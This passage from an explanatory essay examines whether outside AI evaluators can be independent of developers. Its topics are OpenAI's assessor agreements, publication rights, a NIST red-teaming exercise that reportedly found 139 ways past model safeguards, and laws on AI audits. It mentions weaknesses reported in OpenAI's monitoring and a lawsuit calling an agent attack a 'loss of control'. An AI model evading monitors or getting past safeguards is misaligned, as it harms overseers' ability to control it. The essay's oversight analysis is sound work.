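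| Transluce | Six weeks, with a second assessment of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

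The rules for Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are the most carefully designed. If an employee tells Apollo's team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from office gossip and still gives readers a warning. But if an employee who isn't on the approved list raises a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

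An actual employee could do both, so OpenAI hasn't yet given anyone employee-like access. It says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knows the arrangements well because he had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also has reason to resent the company.

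Thezvi's more serious criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four study models, monitors or tests, which is useful, and OpenAI wasn't legally obliged to invite any of them. But none of them has the job of asking whether managers ignored a warning.

### Can a tester be independent of the company that lets it in?

Many critics think that arrangements of this kind can't be independent at all. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argues that OpenAI had broad editorial control, could refuse future access and could stop providing free use of its models. The argument has four premises:

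1. The developer gives the tester money or something else of value.
2. The developer decides whether the tester gets in, and whether it gets in again.
3. A tester who depends on a developer in these ways will go easy on it.
4. The developer can edit the report, so readers can't tell whether the tester went easy.

If all four are true, readers should give the report little weight.

Developers don't always pay their outside evaluators. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But support can take other forms, and Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reports that OpenAI compensates assessors with either funding or subsidised computing. Instead of hiring their own evaluators, developers could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the evaluators. A dozen online shops could do this to test their refund assistants. Someone other than the shops would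 have to appoint the fund's managers, however, or the testers would depend on all 12 shops instead of one.

The second premise holds in nearly every case described so far, and a common fund wouldn't change it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can approve individual members of some of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. Some of the measures against leaks would make evaluators more dependent. For example, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI that can't also work at Anthropic would lose all its embedded work if OpenAI dismissed it.

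Having several evaluators helps somewhat, because a developer that dismisses one after a harsh report still has to explain itself to the others. But it also makes each evaluator easier to replace, and evaluators can check each other only if their assignments overlap. The assignments of the four evaluators at OpenAI overlap only partly. A law giving evaluators a right of access would address the second premise far more directly.

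The evidence for the third premise is mixed. The two outsourced testers in China show that clients and bosses apply pressure, and that an order to stop can work. On the other hand, METR refused to vouch for its own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo withheld a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Evaluators also have a commercial reason to be strict, since developers have no use for approval that nobody believes. But we see only the criticism that evaluators published, and outsiders would probably never know if one of them had dropped a question to keep its access.

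Listed companies pay the accountants who audit them, and the law still treats those accountants as independent. It also requires them to be licensed, limits their other business with the client and lets shareholders sue them. AI evaluators have far fewer of these safeguards, and even with them, accountants have been lenient with important clients, as Enron's auditors were.

Publication rights bear on the fourth premise, and small differences in their wording matter a lot. Under Apollo's terms, a reader will know that OpenAI removed something and how much the removal matters. Under the summer pilot's terms, the reader might not know that anything is missing. In the Hugging Face case, the authors vouched for their conclusions, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report. The right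 to disclose redactions doesn't help much with changes of emphasis. The evaluators could instead leave their own text unchanged and publish the developer's comments separately.

Legal protection matters for the third premise as well as the fourth. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against company retaliation. Employees who talk to evaluators may need the same protection. Thezvi writes that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make employees more guarded when evaluators interview them.

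So the argument proves less than its supporters claim. It gives good reason to doubt that a paid and invited tester chose the most awkward questions, but weaker reason to doubt what the tester found, especially if the findings are unfavourable, because the tester reported those against its own interest. For example, readers have little reason to suspect flattery when an evaluator that needs OpenAI's permission to return reports a serious flaw, but they should ask what it was allowed to look at if it reports no problems.

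### A government report that never appeared

A public body has its own reasons to keep results quiet, even though it doesn't depend on a developer for its income. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on AI safety. The targets included Meta's language model Llama and software that generates video avatars. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards.

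They also tested NIST's own framework for the risks of generative AI and found some of its categories too vague to use. Other organisations that rely on the framework would have wanted to know this.

NIST finished a report and never published it. Several people told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. One participant suspected that the reason was political hostility to diversity programmes, while another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so this account relies entirely on WIRED's sources, who don't fully agree.

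Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so some of them presumably learned about their own products, but everyone else who used the same models did not. The following July, the administration's AI action plan called for this kind of red teaming and for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the framework.

Officials did not need to please Meta, but the result still stayed private. A government institute therefore needs publication rules as much as a contractor does. For example, before a test it could publicly commit to publishing the results by a fixed date, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Officials could still break the commitment, but the public would be able to see that they had.

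### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can usually withdraw from them. The law has begun to change this slightly.

The European Union's code of practice makes it harder for developers who sign it to do without outside evaluators. But the developer still chooses the evaluators and judges whether the risks are acceptable. The code therefore helps more with getting a test done than with delaying a release when a tester thinks it should wait.

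Under DORA, a European financial law, a firm needs the authority's approval to use its own testers. The code has no equivalent check on an AI developer's choice of testers.

In the United States, Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and a legal duty of this kind could fill the gap that thezvi found in OpenAI's agreements. Its practical effect will depend on who chooses the auditor, whether an unfavorable audit has consequences for a release, and how much of the audit the public can read. A company that can pick a friendly auditor and keep the report private must undergo an audit but still decides whether to stop a test, delay a release or publish a result.

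The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed at the end of September 2026 is voluntary. It provides for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions on how to carry them out, according to RBC-Ukraine. OpenAI says that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. They may well do so, because commitments are easy to meet when the accord doesn't specify a method. Altman's promise of employee-like access was more specific, so critics could compare it with the terms and find the difference.

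States can also act after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may force a company to produce internal messages that no embedded evaluator has been able to read, but it comes too late to delay the release in question. OpenAI has yet to answer the claims in court.

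The refund assistant is too modest for most of these rules, so the contractor has only its contract. Three additions to the specimen page would cost the company little:

- If the company ends the test early or removes something from the scope, it pays for all the remaining days. A product manager then saves no money by stopping a test that is going badly.
- If the retest shows that more than one false claim in 100 wins over £20, the company can release the assistant only with the written reasons of a director who isn't responsible for the launch date.
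- Ninety days after release, the contractor may publish one page that states which snapshot it tested, for how long, what the company took out of scope and how many serious findings remained open. The company can remove details that would help a fraudster, but the page has to show where it did so.

The second term would apply on day 57 because forged photographs still worked one time in ten. The director might still release the assistant, perhaps with a low cap on refunds, but she would have to explain her decision in writing, knowing that the contractor could publish its page three months later.
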